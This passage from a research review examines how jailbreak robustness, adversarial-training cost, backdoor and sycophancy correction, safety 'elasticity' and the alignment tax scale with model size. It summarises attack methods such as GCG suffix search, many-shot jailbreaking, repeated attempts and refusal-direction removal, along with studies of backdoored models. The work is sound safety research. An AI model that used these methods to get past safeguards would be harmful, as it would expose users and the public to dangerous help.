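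A cleaner experiment would start with several base models that had the same pretraining data and differ only in size. Researchers would give each one the same safety examples, training method and preference model, and repeat the training several times to see how much the results vary by chance. They would test every model with the same requests, system prompt, attackers, number of attempts and judge. They would report the results of each attack separately, along with how often each model refuses harmless requests.

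A fair comparison of model sizes could either hold the safety data fixed or increase it with model size. Holding it fixed would test whether size itself makes refusals more robust. But a developer who can afford a larger model may also buy more safety data for it, and would want to know how robust the model becomes with both. The two experiments could give different results.

Researchers could test the effect of capability separately by using attackers that range from much weaker than every target to much stronger. If robustness depends mainly on the capability gap between attacker and target, a more capable target should lose its advantage when the attacker improves by the same amount. If it depends more on safety training, some models should remain robust even against stronger attackers, as the early Llama models did.

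### Human attackers and better open models

Panfilov and colleagues used their median curve to forecast how well human attackers will do against future models. They assumed that a human attacker would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro and that this score would stay fixed as models improve. The table applies their equation to that human and to two model attackers. The 62% column matches their strongest model attacker, and the 80% column is for a hypothetical stronger one.

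| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Attacker at 62% | Attacker at 80% | Human at 89.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 83% | 95% |
| 75% | 14% | 43% | 75% |
| 85% | 5% | 20% | 49% |
| 95% | under 1% | 3% | 11% |

Down each column, the attacker stays the same while the target improves. The attacker may become less effective because the target may get better at recognising what a request is for and at following its safety rules. This would also make testing harder for developers, because the people they pay to look for jailbreaks would find fewer of the weaknesses that remain.

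Each row of the table shows that a model already in use is predicted to become easier to jailbreak as attackers improve. If a company releases a model that scores 85% when the best downloadable attacker scores 62%, the predicted attack success rate is 5%. If someone later releases an open model that scores 80%, the predicted rate rises to 20%, although the company's model has not changed. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that companies retest their existing models whenever a much stronger open model appears. If open models improved as fast as commercial ones, the gap between them would stay the same, and larger targets would gain no lasting protection.

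The forecast for humans is much less certain than the results for models, because no people took part in the experiment. MMLU-Pro measures academic knowledge and reasoning, and a person's score may be a poor predictor of their skill at jailbreaking. Among the model attackers, scores on psychology and other social-science questions predicted success better than scores on science and mathematics, perhaps because persuasion matters. People also learn from earlier attempts, use AI tools and share what works, and a single simple discovery, such as the past-tense attack, can work against many models.

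New attack methods could change the forecast too. TAP succeeded more often than the other three attacks when the target was much more capable than the attacker, so how large a gap protects a model depends on the attack method. A model trained specifically to jailbreak others might also do much better than expected from its general test scores. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but note that current attackers of this kind often do poorly against newer targets.

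### The harm done when refusals fail

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2025) estimates how the harm from a failed refusal changes with model size by comparing open models before and after their safeguards are removed. The models tested were Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

Testing dangerous help directly would require a set of dangerous questions with correct answers, which would itself be risky to publish. The researchers instead estimated it as

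effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber threats. The questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests from a separate set that the model answers. The safety gap is the change in the product of accuracy and compliance when someone removes the safeguards.

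On biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Compliance with dangerous requests was usually below 5% for the original models but reached 95% for models without safeguards. The product of accuracy and compliance therefore stayed low for most of the original models at every size, but increased with size once the safeguards were removed. Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern.

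Suppose two models without safeguards both comply with 90% of dangerous requests. With the accuracy of the smallest and largest Llama models, their scores would be about 0.50 and 0.77. This may understate the difference, because guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. If we rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero, the smallest model's accuracy is 40% and the largest's is 80%. At the same rate of compliance, the larger model would then provide twice as much accurate help, so an attack would have to succeed half as often against it to keep the expected amount the same.

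Fine-tuning to remove the safeguards typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Removing the refusal direction from the weights caused little loss of quality at any size.

Dombrowski and colleagues also argue that refusals improve with size, because the original models' scores stayed roughly constant even though accuracy rose. The evidence for this is weaker. Most of the original models complied so rarely that small differences are hard to interpret, and Llama-3.3-70B complied much more often than the rest of its family. The requests also contained no jailbreaks, so the result doesn't show that larger models resist attacks better.

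The formula is only a rough measure of danger. It treats knowledge and compliance as independent, but a model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly may still give poor instructions when asked for a complete plan. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overestimate dangerous capability for this reason. A person who jailbreaks a model may also get a worse answer than someone who has removed its safeguards, particularly if the attack requires an odd format or style. The study measures what a model could provide once it no longer refuses, but not how often a jailbreak would produce the same help.

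## How the cost of safety training grows with model size

Comparisons between released models show how robust each one is, but not how much safety training that took. A developer planning a larger model needs to know whether safety training will take up a growing or shrinking share of the budget. Researchers can measure this by training models of many sizes against the same attacks and recording the computing power used. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues ran the first large public experiment of this kind in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), mostly on models that classify text instead of answering requests.

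### Size without adversarial training

Pythia is an open family of language models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, which helps isolate the effect of size. Howe and colleagues turned ten Pythia models into classifiers with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion weights. They replaced each model's last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that outputs one of two labels. They also made classifiers from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each classifier on 20,000 examples of a task, such as detecting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, or choosing the more harmless of two chatbot conversations.

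They then added text to inputs that a classifier had labelled correctly, and counted an attack as successful if the label changed. This method requires no judge, and even the smallest models did well on most of the tasks before the attack. Refusals are harder to compare across sizes, because the smallest Qwen2.5 chat model refused only 56% of StrongREJECT's harmful requests without an attack. The drawback of using classifiers is that one wrong label may be much easier to cause than a long harmful answer.

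Larger classifiers were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, GCG, an attack that searches for a suffix that fools the model, succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to pick the longer of two words, size made no apparent difference. The results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed, with smaller differences between sizes.

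The Qwen2.5 chat models were an exception, as their refusals on StrongREJECT became steadily more robust with size. Unlike the classifiers, these models had already been through safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones learned more from it. The test can't confirm this, because Qwen's developers, not the researchers, controlled that training.

The trend was much clearer for the attacker's spending. In most cases, success followed a nearly straight line on a suitable scale:

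logit(attack success rate) = a × log(attack compute) + b

Here compute is the number of calculations the attack requires, and the logit is the same transformation that Panfilov and colleagues applied to test scores. When success is rare, the equation is close to a power law. If a were 0.5, an attacker would need four times the compute to double a low success rate. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, one of the researchers explains that larger models tended to start with a lower attack success rate and have a shallower slope, so attackers needed more compute for each further gain. The researchers measured attack compute as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain the model. The pattern held for most combinations of model family, task and attack.

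### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues next used adversarial training on the classifiers. In each round they attacked 200 more examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size, usually without reducing accuracy on ordinary text. The largest Qwen2.5 model they trained this way had 7 billion weights.

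Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and therefore fewer examples, to become as robust as smaller ones. But each example takes more compute in a larger model, so they still needed more compute in total. Where larger models started out more robust, they stayed ahead, but the training didn't widen the gap because smaller models improved at about the same rate.

The researchers also tested the models on attacks left out of training. Training on GCG protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker search. Training on random strings did less to protect against GCG, and it helped small models more than large ones. The researchers suspect that small models benefited from learning a crude rule, such as ignoring strange text at the end, which was not enough to improve the larger models.

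Attacks placed elsewhere in the prompt were a harder test, because all the training attacks had come at the end. When the researchers inserted the attack text 90% of the way through, the larger Pythia models kept most of their protection against attacks on spam detection, while the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the text came at the start, no model was reliably protected, though the researchers ran this test only once per model because it was expensive. Greater size seems to have helped the models generalise to a small change in the attack's position, but not to a large one.

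### Attack compute and defence compute

An attacker and a defender can both buy more compute, so Howe and colleagues asked which of them gets more from it. For each model, they plotted the compute spent on adversarial training, D, against the compute an attacker would need to reach a 2% success rate, A. On logarithmic scales, the trend is roughly a straight line:

A = c × Dˢ

The exponent s is the slope of the line. If s were 1, an attacker would have to double their compute to keep the same success rate whenever the defender doubled theirs. In the experiments, s was below 1 at every model size, so the attacker needed less than double.

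If s is 0.5 and the defender doubles D, the attacker needs 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as much compute to keep succeeding 2% of the time. An attacker who also doubled their compute would therefore succeed more often. To cancel out a doubling by the attacker, the defender would have to quadruple D. The defender fared even worse against attacks that differed from those used in training.

Larger models shifted the whole line in the defender's favour, so the attacker needed more compute against a given amount of defence compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. This could happen without s rising above 1, because c could grow enough with model size to outweigh the shallow slope.

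However, the defender does adversarial training once and it protects every later conversation, whereas the attacker's figure is the compute needed to attack a single input with a 2% chance of success. The balance also depends on the methods used. Howe and colleagues note that disturbing the activations directly, instead of searching for suffixes, might improve the slope for the defender.

### The alignment burden

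Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, turns the question about cost into a quantity that researchers can measure. The paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026. It defines the alignment burden as the amount of some resource that a given method needs to bring a model of a given size to a fixed safety target, and models it as

B(N) = a × N^α

N is the size of the model, a sets the overall level of the burden, and α determines how quickly the burden grows with N. The burden could be measured in training data, compute, failures that need correcting, or ability the model loses during safety training. If the developer's budget is proportional to N, the burden takes up a shrinking share of it when α is below 1, a constant share when α is 1, and a growing share when α is above 1. α can differ by type of risk and training method.

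Canale estimated α for adversarial training by reanalysing Howe and colleagues' published data on spam detection, which covered eight Pythia models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights. He registered his method and decision rule before looking at the outcomes. He measured the burden as the compute needed to reduce the success rate of a fixed-length GCG search to 10% with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary text.

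The estimate of α was 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. At that estimate, a model ten times larger would need about four times (10^0.60) as much defence compute. Its pretraining compute would be ten times higher, because the Pythia models were all trained on the same amount of text, which makes pretraining compute proportional to size.

| Quantity | For a model ten times larger |
|---|---|
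| Attacked and clean examples needed | 0.4 times as many |
| Compute per example | 10 times as much |
| Total defence compute | 4 times as much |
| Pretraining compute | 10 times as much |
| Defence compute as a share of pretraining | 0.4 times as large |

Larger models can need more compute for safety training, but less relative to their pretraining compute. Across the model sizes that Canale studied, the defence compute rose in absolute terms but fell from about 0.3% of the pretraining compute to 0.03%. A tenfold increase in model size would multiply the defence compute by 2.6 at the lower end of his interval and by 6.0 at the upper end.

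The result also helps explain why the offence-defence line moved in the defender's favour. A GCG search with a fixed number of steps takes about ten times as much compute on a model that is ten times larger. If the defender can keep the search's success rate at 10% with only four times as much compute, the ratio of attack compute to defence compute rises by a factor of 2.5. This applies only to attackers who have to supply the compute for the search. A larger model adds little work for a person who finds a simple rewording that works.

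### How far the estimate can be trusted

The main weakness of the reanalysis is that the training procedure changed with model size. To spend similar amounts of compute on each model, Howe and colleagues trained the smaller ones for more rounds, against attacks that became stronger more gradually. This probably overstated the compute needed to protect the small models, and so made α too low. The four smallest models shared the same procedure and gave an estimate for α of 0.25, but with so few sizes the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to be conclusive.

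The exponents for other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49, although one was too uncertain for Canale to classify under his registered rule. When the models trained on random strings instead of GCG attacks, none reached the required robustness, however much training the researchers tried, so α could not be measured for that method. Each exponent therefore applies to a particular method and is weak evidence about whether safety training in general scales well.

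Canale also proves that measurements on small models can underestimate the burden on large ones. Suppose the burden has two parts, one that grows slowly and one that grows quickly:

B(N) = 100 × N^0.5 + N^1.2

With N in billions of weights, the burden is 101 for a model of 1 billion weights and 332 for one of 10 billion, which looks like a power law with an exponent of about 0.52. Extending that law to 1 trillion weights gives a burden of about 3,600. The true figure is about 7,100, because the term that was negligible in the small models is now the larger of the two. The proof assumes that the burden is a sum of power laws, which might not hold for real training.

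If developers train larger models on more text, pretraining compute grows faster than N. The share of compute used for safety training would then fall faster than in Pythia, provided the extra text left α unchanged.

### Correcting other behaviour

For a second preregistered study, Canale trained models himself, using the same procedure at every size. The problems to correct were sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user had stated), false answers to factual questions, risky preferences such as a desire for power, and a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off). He used Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, except in the backdoor test, which stopped at 14 billion. The table shows how the compute needed to correct each problem grew with model size. The intervals are wider than usual because they allow for five analyses at once.

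| Problem | α | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Risky preferences | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |
| Backdoor with a known trigger | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 |
| Backdoor with an unknown trigger | No estimate | No estimate |

False answers and risky preferences took relatively less training to correct as the models grew. The results for sycophancy and the backdoor were too uncertain to classify. When the trainer didn't know the trigger, safety training removed the backdoor at only one of five model sizes, so there were too few successes to fit a curve.

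Further analysis weakens the favourable results. Larger models started with fewer false answers and so had less to correct. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own initial error rate, α for false answers rose to 0.57 and its interval reached 1.00. The cost of correcting risky preferences also rose more steeply among the larger models. In an exploratory fit, the exponent at 72 billion weights was about 1, so the advantage of size may have disappeared at that size. Both results held up on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion weights, but the one for risky preferences depended on the smallest model.

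None of the four problems was a jailbreak. Canale tried jailbreaks with fixed templates while developing the study but dropped them before registering it. The models also chose between two prepared answers, so the training may have partly taught them how to handle that format. The compute figures leave out the work of finding the problems and checking the corrections. For models with at least 3 billion weights, evaluation took between 45% and 71% of the processor time.

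Worse behavior in larger models before safety training does not by itself show that they are harder to correct. Before training, the rate of agreement with the user's opinion rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest. But when Canale repeated the training at 72 billion weights with two more random starting points, the model needed only 128 to 256 examples to reach the target, about as many as the 14- and 32-billion-weight models.

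### Elasticity

The alignment burden measures the cost of making a model safe, but not how long the safety lasts under further training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour. They call this tendency elasticity and report that it grows with model size.

Ji and colleagues base their argument on the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a token probability p, that token can be stored in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make the stored text smaller. The researchers therefore treat training as compressing several datasets with one model of limited size. Such a model saves the most space overall by prioritizing the largest dataset, which is the pretraining text.

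Suppose a model has learned from a large pretraining dataset and a much smaller alignment dataset, and then a still smaller third dataset is added. Ji and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the fit to both earlier datasets gets worse, but at very different rates. The rate for the alignment data is larger by a factor of roughly

size of pretraining data ÷ size of alignment data

With 1 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 100 million tokens of alignment data, the pretraining dataset is about 10,000 times larger. One analogy treats the two datasets as springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same force.

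The proof treats the three datasets as one combined collection. Real models learn from them one after another, and the most recent training can have more influence than its size would suggest, so the theorem may not describe what happens in practice. The theorem also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, and Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the main limitation of their theory.

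Their experiments test for two effects. The first, resistance, means that a model is easier to move back towards its pretrained behaviour than away from it. The researchers fine-tuned three Llama base models on each of three datasets and saved three versions during each run. They trained earlier versions to imitate later ones, and vice versa. The training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the two directions used different text, which may not have been equally easy to predict.

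The second effect, rebound, is that a model with more safety training loses its safe behaviour faster when someone trains it in the opposite direction. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to resistance as the models approached their pretrained behaviour.

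Ji and colleagues repeated this experiment on Qwen models with 0.5 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion weights. In larger models, the initial fall was faster and the later one slower. They present this as evidence that rebound increases with size, but leave a quantitative test of that relationship to future work. They also found more rebound in TinyLlama, a small open model, when it had been pretrained on more text, so differences in pretraining data could explain part of the trend among the Qwen models.

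Later studies support the general idea more than the claim about size. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models quickly returned to their original performance under reversed training, however long the earlier fine-tuning had lasted. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied which harmless examples do the most damage by ranking them by gradient size, which shows how strongly each would change the weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, training on the fifth with the largest gradients raised the attack success rate from 2.1% to 18.4%, while training on a fifth from the middle raised it only to 5.8%.

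The high-gradient examples also brought the model's output closer to its base model's, as elasticity predicts. But their updates to the weights pointed back toward the base model only slightly more than those from other examples, and only in the final layer. Many of these examples simply had much shorter answers than chat models usually give. The study used models with 4 billion to 8 billion weights, so it doesn't test whether elasticity grows with size.

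A large model could need only a small share of its pretraining compute to become safe and still lose that safety quickly under further training, so elasticity is compatible with an alignment burden that grows slowly. Users who can only send prompts cannot cause this loss, because prompts do not change the weights. Elasticity matters more for models that anyone can download and for companies that let customers fine-tune their models.

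### How success grows with the attacker's effort

An attacker who only sends prompts can still put in more effort by writing longer prompts or making more attempts. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the model may continue the pattern. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) found that the attack's effectiveness follows a power law in the number of examples, up to hundreds of them, and that it tends to work better on larger models. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) also found a power law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

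The measure in these studies is the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer, which falls as the answer becomes more probable. In simplified form, after n examples it is

C × n^(−k)

C sets the starting level, and k sets the rate at which further examples help the attacker. According to Schaeffer, a co-author of *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, fine-tuning against the attack increased the number of examples it needed, but the attack still followed the same scaling law. In the formula, this means raising C without changing k. Suppose k is 0.5 and fine-tuning doubles C. The attacker then needs four times as many examples to make the harmful answer as probable as before, so the fine-tuning helps only if that many examples exceed the model's limit on prompt length.

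Fine-tuning may struggle to change k partly because the attack relies on a useful ability, learning from examples in the prompt. *Many-shot jailbreaking*, Anthropic's summary of its research, reports that learning from harmless examples follows the same kind of power law as the attack. A model that stopped learning from examples would resist the attack but would be less useful. Larger models tend to learn faster from examples, so better capability could make this attack more effective even if it made others less so.

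Repeated attempts need no special ability from the model. Suppose each attempt at a harmful request has a 0.1% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

A success rate that looks negligible in a test with one attempt per request may therefore offer little protection against an automated attacker.

The average jailbreak success rate grows more slowly with repeated attempts when some requests are much harder than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses earlier jailbreak results in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law in the number of attempts. This pattern can arise when the chance of success varies between requests, because easy requests succeed early and difficult ones take much longer.

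How quickly repeated attempts reduce the chance that an attack fails can depend on the strength of the model and the attack. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adversarial prompts made this chance fall much faster against a small Llama model, consistent with exponential decay. Against a stronger commercial model, it still seemed to follow the slower power law. This is some evidence that stronger models take more attempts to jailbreak, but the comparison doesn't show whether size or safety training was responsible.

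### Missing measurements

Nobody has published an estimate of how the cost of making refusals robust grows with size across frontier chat models. Such an estimate would need models that differ only in size and have had no safety training. The largest Pythia model in Canale's estimate has 2.6 billion weights, while Qwen3-235B has about 90 times as many. Extending the estimate to a model that large would also mean moving from classifying spam to writing complete answers, and from one kind of suffix to attacks that can take almost any form.

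Leading companies could make these measurements, but they generally do not disclose their models' sizes or how much they spend on safety training, and outsiders need both figures to calculate the burden. Simpler defences have shown more regular trends so far. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found in 20 base models that the lowest error of classifiers that use a model's activations falls as a power law in the model's size.

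A useful measurement for chat models would also have to limit overrefusal and lost ability, since a model that refuses everything would meet any safety target. Spam classifiers avoid this problem because their ordinary accuracy drops when they stop doing their task. For a chat model, α may depend on how many refusals of harmless requests the developer is willing to accept.

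## What safety training does to a model's knowledge

A model that gives fewer correct answers after safety training may have lost the knowledge, may still have it but no longer use it, or may be refusing to state it. Critics who say that safety training "erases" pretrained knowledge often fail to distinguish these cases. A developer would have to teach lost knowledge again, but a better prompt or a little training can get the model to use knowledge it still has. If the model is refusing, anyone with a working jailbreak can still get the knowledge.

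### Telling lost knowledge from hidden knowledge

Refusals are the easiest of these to identify. A tester can count them, or ask a harmless question that draws on the same facts. If a model refuses to help someone make a poison but correctly answers an exam question about the poison's chemistry, the model still contains that knowledge.

When a model tries to answer and gets it wrong, the output alone can't show whether the knowledge is gone, but changing the prompt can help test this. According to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), Kotha and colleagues found in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024) that a different prompt can restore capabilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. Unless the new prompt gives away the answer, the ability must have survived in the weights, because prompting doesn't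 change them.

Researchers can also use a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) describes models trained on random labels to make them "forget" a skill. Probes could still extract the right answers about as well as before this training. This shows that the information is still in the model, but not that the model could use it without the probe.

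A relearning test is closer to what an attacker might do. The tester briefly trains the model on text about a subject, leaving out the answers to the test questions, and checks whether accuracy returns. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) applied this test to models after attempts to erase particular concepts, and found that the recovery levelled off within two passes through the text. The related text may have helped the models infer some answers rather than recover them. But *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found, in a simplified setting, that even training on unrelated material could bring back erased knowledge. This training mostly moved the weights back along the path they had taken during the erasure.

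The last three studies tested methods meant to remove knowledge or skills. Refusal training isn't meant to remove either, so there is even less reason to expect that it does. None of the tests can prove that knowledge is completely gone, because a better prompt or longer training might still recover it.

### The alignment tax

Early studies reached different conclusions about whether alignment reduces a model's abilities. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reported that modest interventions did not compromise the performance of large models. These interventions included prompting, which does not change the weights. Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF, which does change them, and found performance losses in InstructGPT that they called an alignment tax.

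Ouyang and colleagues partly repaired InstructGPT's lost performance by mixing in updates on pretraining text. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but still trailed it on two reading-comprehension tests and on translation. They also tried a stronger KL penalty, but it significantly lowered the reward and did not fully restore performance on the reading tests.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues found that the tax depended on model size. They trained Anthropic models of several sizes on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers, with crowdworkers trying to provoke harmful ones. The study is therefore more relevant to refusals than InstructGPT's general instruction training. The small models got worse on a wide range of tests. The models with 13 billion and 52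 billion weights did better when the prompt contained no examples, and about as well as before when it contained some.

That pattern suggests RLHF helped the larger models use what they already knew. Examples in a prompt show a base model what kind of answer the tester wants, and RLHF gave no advantage over a base model that had them. The larger models improved on every test except TriviaQA, which asks for isolated facts, so their gains don't rule out some loss of factual recall. Bai and colleagues warned that extrapolating from small models could lead to the wrong conclusions about alignment.

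### How one task interferes with another

The same weights serve many tasks, so a change that helps with one can harm another. Suppose g₁ is the gradient of the loss on an old task and g₂ is the gradient on a new one. A small training step on the new task, with learning rate η, changes the old task's loss by approximately

−η (g₁ · g₂)

The old task therefore improves if the gradients point in similar directions, and gets worse if they oppose each other.

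A training step can lower a model's score without overwriting what the model knows. Palit and colleagues trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, then trained it only on new ones whose answers resembled those in B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as this training continued, and then slowly declined. Since the model never saw A again, the facts it recovered must have survived the collapse.

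Using a simpler model, they traced the collapse to a shift that moved the representations of all the old facts in the same direction. The shift made the model favour the kind of answer found in the new data, which hid the facts in A but left the differences between them mostly intact. Once the network had learned the new facts, training reversed the shift because of the normalisation layer, which keeps activations at a fixed scale. The slow decline came from separate changes to individual facts, which kept accumulating.

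Refusal data could cause a similar shift, because thousands of different requests receive nearly the same answer. Palit and colleagues studied facts, not refusals, so this is only a plausible explanation for some of the tax.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that models can stop producing something long before they stop representing it. They pretrained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped generating text with the missing rules, but they could still interpret those rules in a prompt for orders of magnitude more training steps. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one behaved similarly.

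The two kinds of forgetting also respond differently to the learning rate, η. The number of steps before the behaviour disappears is proportional to 1/η, while the number before the representations decay is proportional to 1/η². With a tenth of the learning rate, the behaviour would therefore take 10 times as many steps to disappear, and the representations would take 100 times as many to decay. A developer who stopped training as soon as the behaviour disappeared would then have damaged the representations much less. Short safety training at a low learning rate is therefore especially unlikely to remove hazardous knowledge.

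### What the remedies protect

The KL penalty in RLHF covers only the training prompts, which may be why strengthening it did so little for InstructGPT's reading comprehension.

Replay protects a wider range of abilities by adding old data to the new training. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, write the combined loss as

L = L(new task) + λ L(replay)

where λ sets how much weight the old data receive. Developers often have no access to a model's pretraining text, so the researchers had the model generate its own substitute. They taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a hardware programming language while penalising changes to its predictions on this generated text. That almost eliminated the drop in accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Here the KL divergence works much better than in InstructGPT because it covers text resembling the pretraining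 data.

LoRA limits the form of the weight changes, but it has no term that protects old behaviour. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) found that models trained with LoRA still forgot, and forgot more as they improved at the new task. In one of the experiments by Marek and colleagues, LoRA learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning.

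Weight averaging happens after training. If θ₀ is the weights before RLHF and θ is the weights afterwards, the developer uses

(1 − a) θ₀ + a θ

with a between 0 and 1. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared this with early stopping, penalties on weight changes, LoRA and distillation, in which the original model's answers guide the new one. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B on preferences for helpful and harmless answers. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily got worse. Every remedy reduced the loss of ability but also gave up some reward, and averaging gave the best trade-off in nearly all cases.

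Averaging also beat replay on two of three benchmarks, even when the replayed text was four times the size of the RLHF data. Lin and colleagues point out that the replayed text was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, so it probably missed much of what the benchmarks tested. They measured alignment by reward, not by resistance to jailbreaks. Moving the weights back towards the earlier model could also restore some of its tendency to give harmful answers, so a developer would need to repeat the attacks on the averaged model.

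### Whether larger models forget less

The clearest evidence that larger models forget less comes from small models trained under controlled conditions. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, carried out 1,500 fine-tuning runs on models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights. They measured forgetting as the rise in a model's loss on pretraining text, and found that it followed

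A × Dᵝ ÷ ((1 + Bp) N)ᵅ + E

N is the model's size, D is the amount of new data, and p is the share of pretraining text mixed in. The other letters are constants that depend on the subject. For scientific papers, α was 0.74, β was 0.30 and B was 544. With these values, making the model ten times larger divides the first term by 5.5, while using ten times as much new data doubles it. Mixing in 1% pretraining text has the same effect in this formula as making the model 6.4 times larger, which divides the first term by about four.

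How much a model forgets during fine-tuning also depends on how long it trained beforehand. Marek and colleagues found that larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, but that a model of a given size forgot more if it had first trained on more text. They argue that a model trained on more text has little room left for new information and has to overwrite some of what it knows. In their most extreme case, a model with 6 million weights had trained on 17,000 tokens per weight, and it could learn more Spanish only by getting worse at English.

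This could explain why the trend is less clear among released models, since developers often train their smaller models for much longer relative to size. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 4 billion to 80 billion weights on legal and medical data, and found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting. The models had already been through instruction training and their pretraining wasn't matched, so the result is better evidence of what developers will encounter than of the effect of size alone.

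Thede and colleagues also show that a single test can miss large changes in a model. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro but 16.4% lower on tests in several languages. Other models became much more likely to refuse requests with missing information, which is a change in their willingness to answer rather than in their knowledge. The losses in the Egida study also depended on the kind of test.

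### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, can lose a great deal of accuracy after a small amount of safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested three of them, all made from the same 32-billion-weight Qwen chat model. They fine-tuned each for five passes on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. One dataset, DirectRefusal, paired every request with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal. The other, SafeChain, used long reasoning. The table shows the results for s1.1-32B, with accuracy averaged over three tests of mathematics and science.

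| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before any reasoning training. SafeChain harmed reasoning less but also reduced harmful answers less. Its results on the other two models varied widely. On the distilled DeepSeek model, accuracy on the science test GPQA fell from 55.6% to 54.6%, and harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. On LIMO-32B, GPQA accuracy fell by eight points, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

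The study shows a large loss of performance, but it doesn't show that the models forgot any mathematics. DirectRefusal trained s1.1 to think briefly and in the same way every time, and a model that did this on hard mathematics would do badly even if its knowledge were intact. Huang and colleagues did not try to recover the lost ability. Their training data also contained no ordinary reasoning problems, an obvious form of replay, so the size of the loss may be due more to this training method than to safety training in general.

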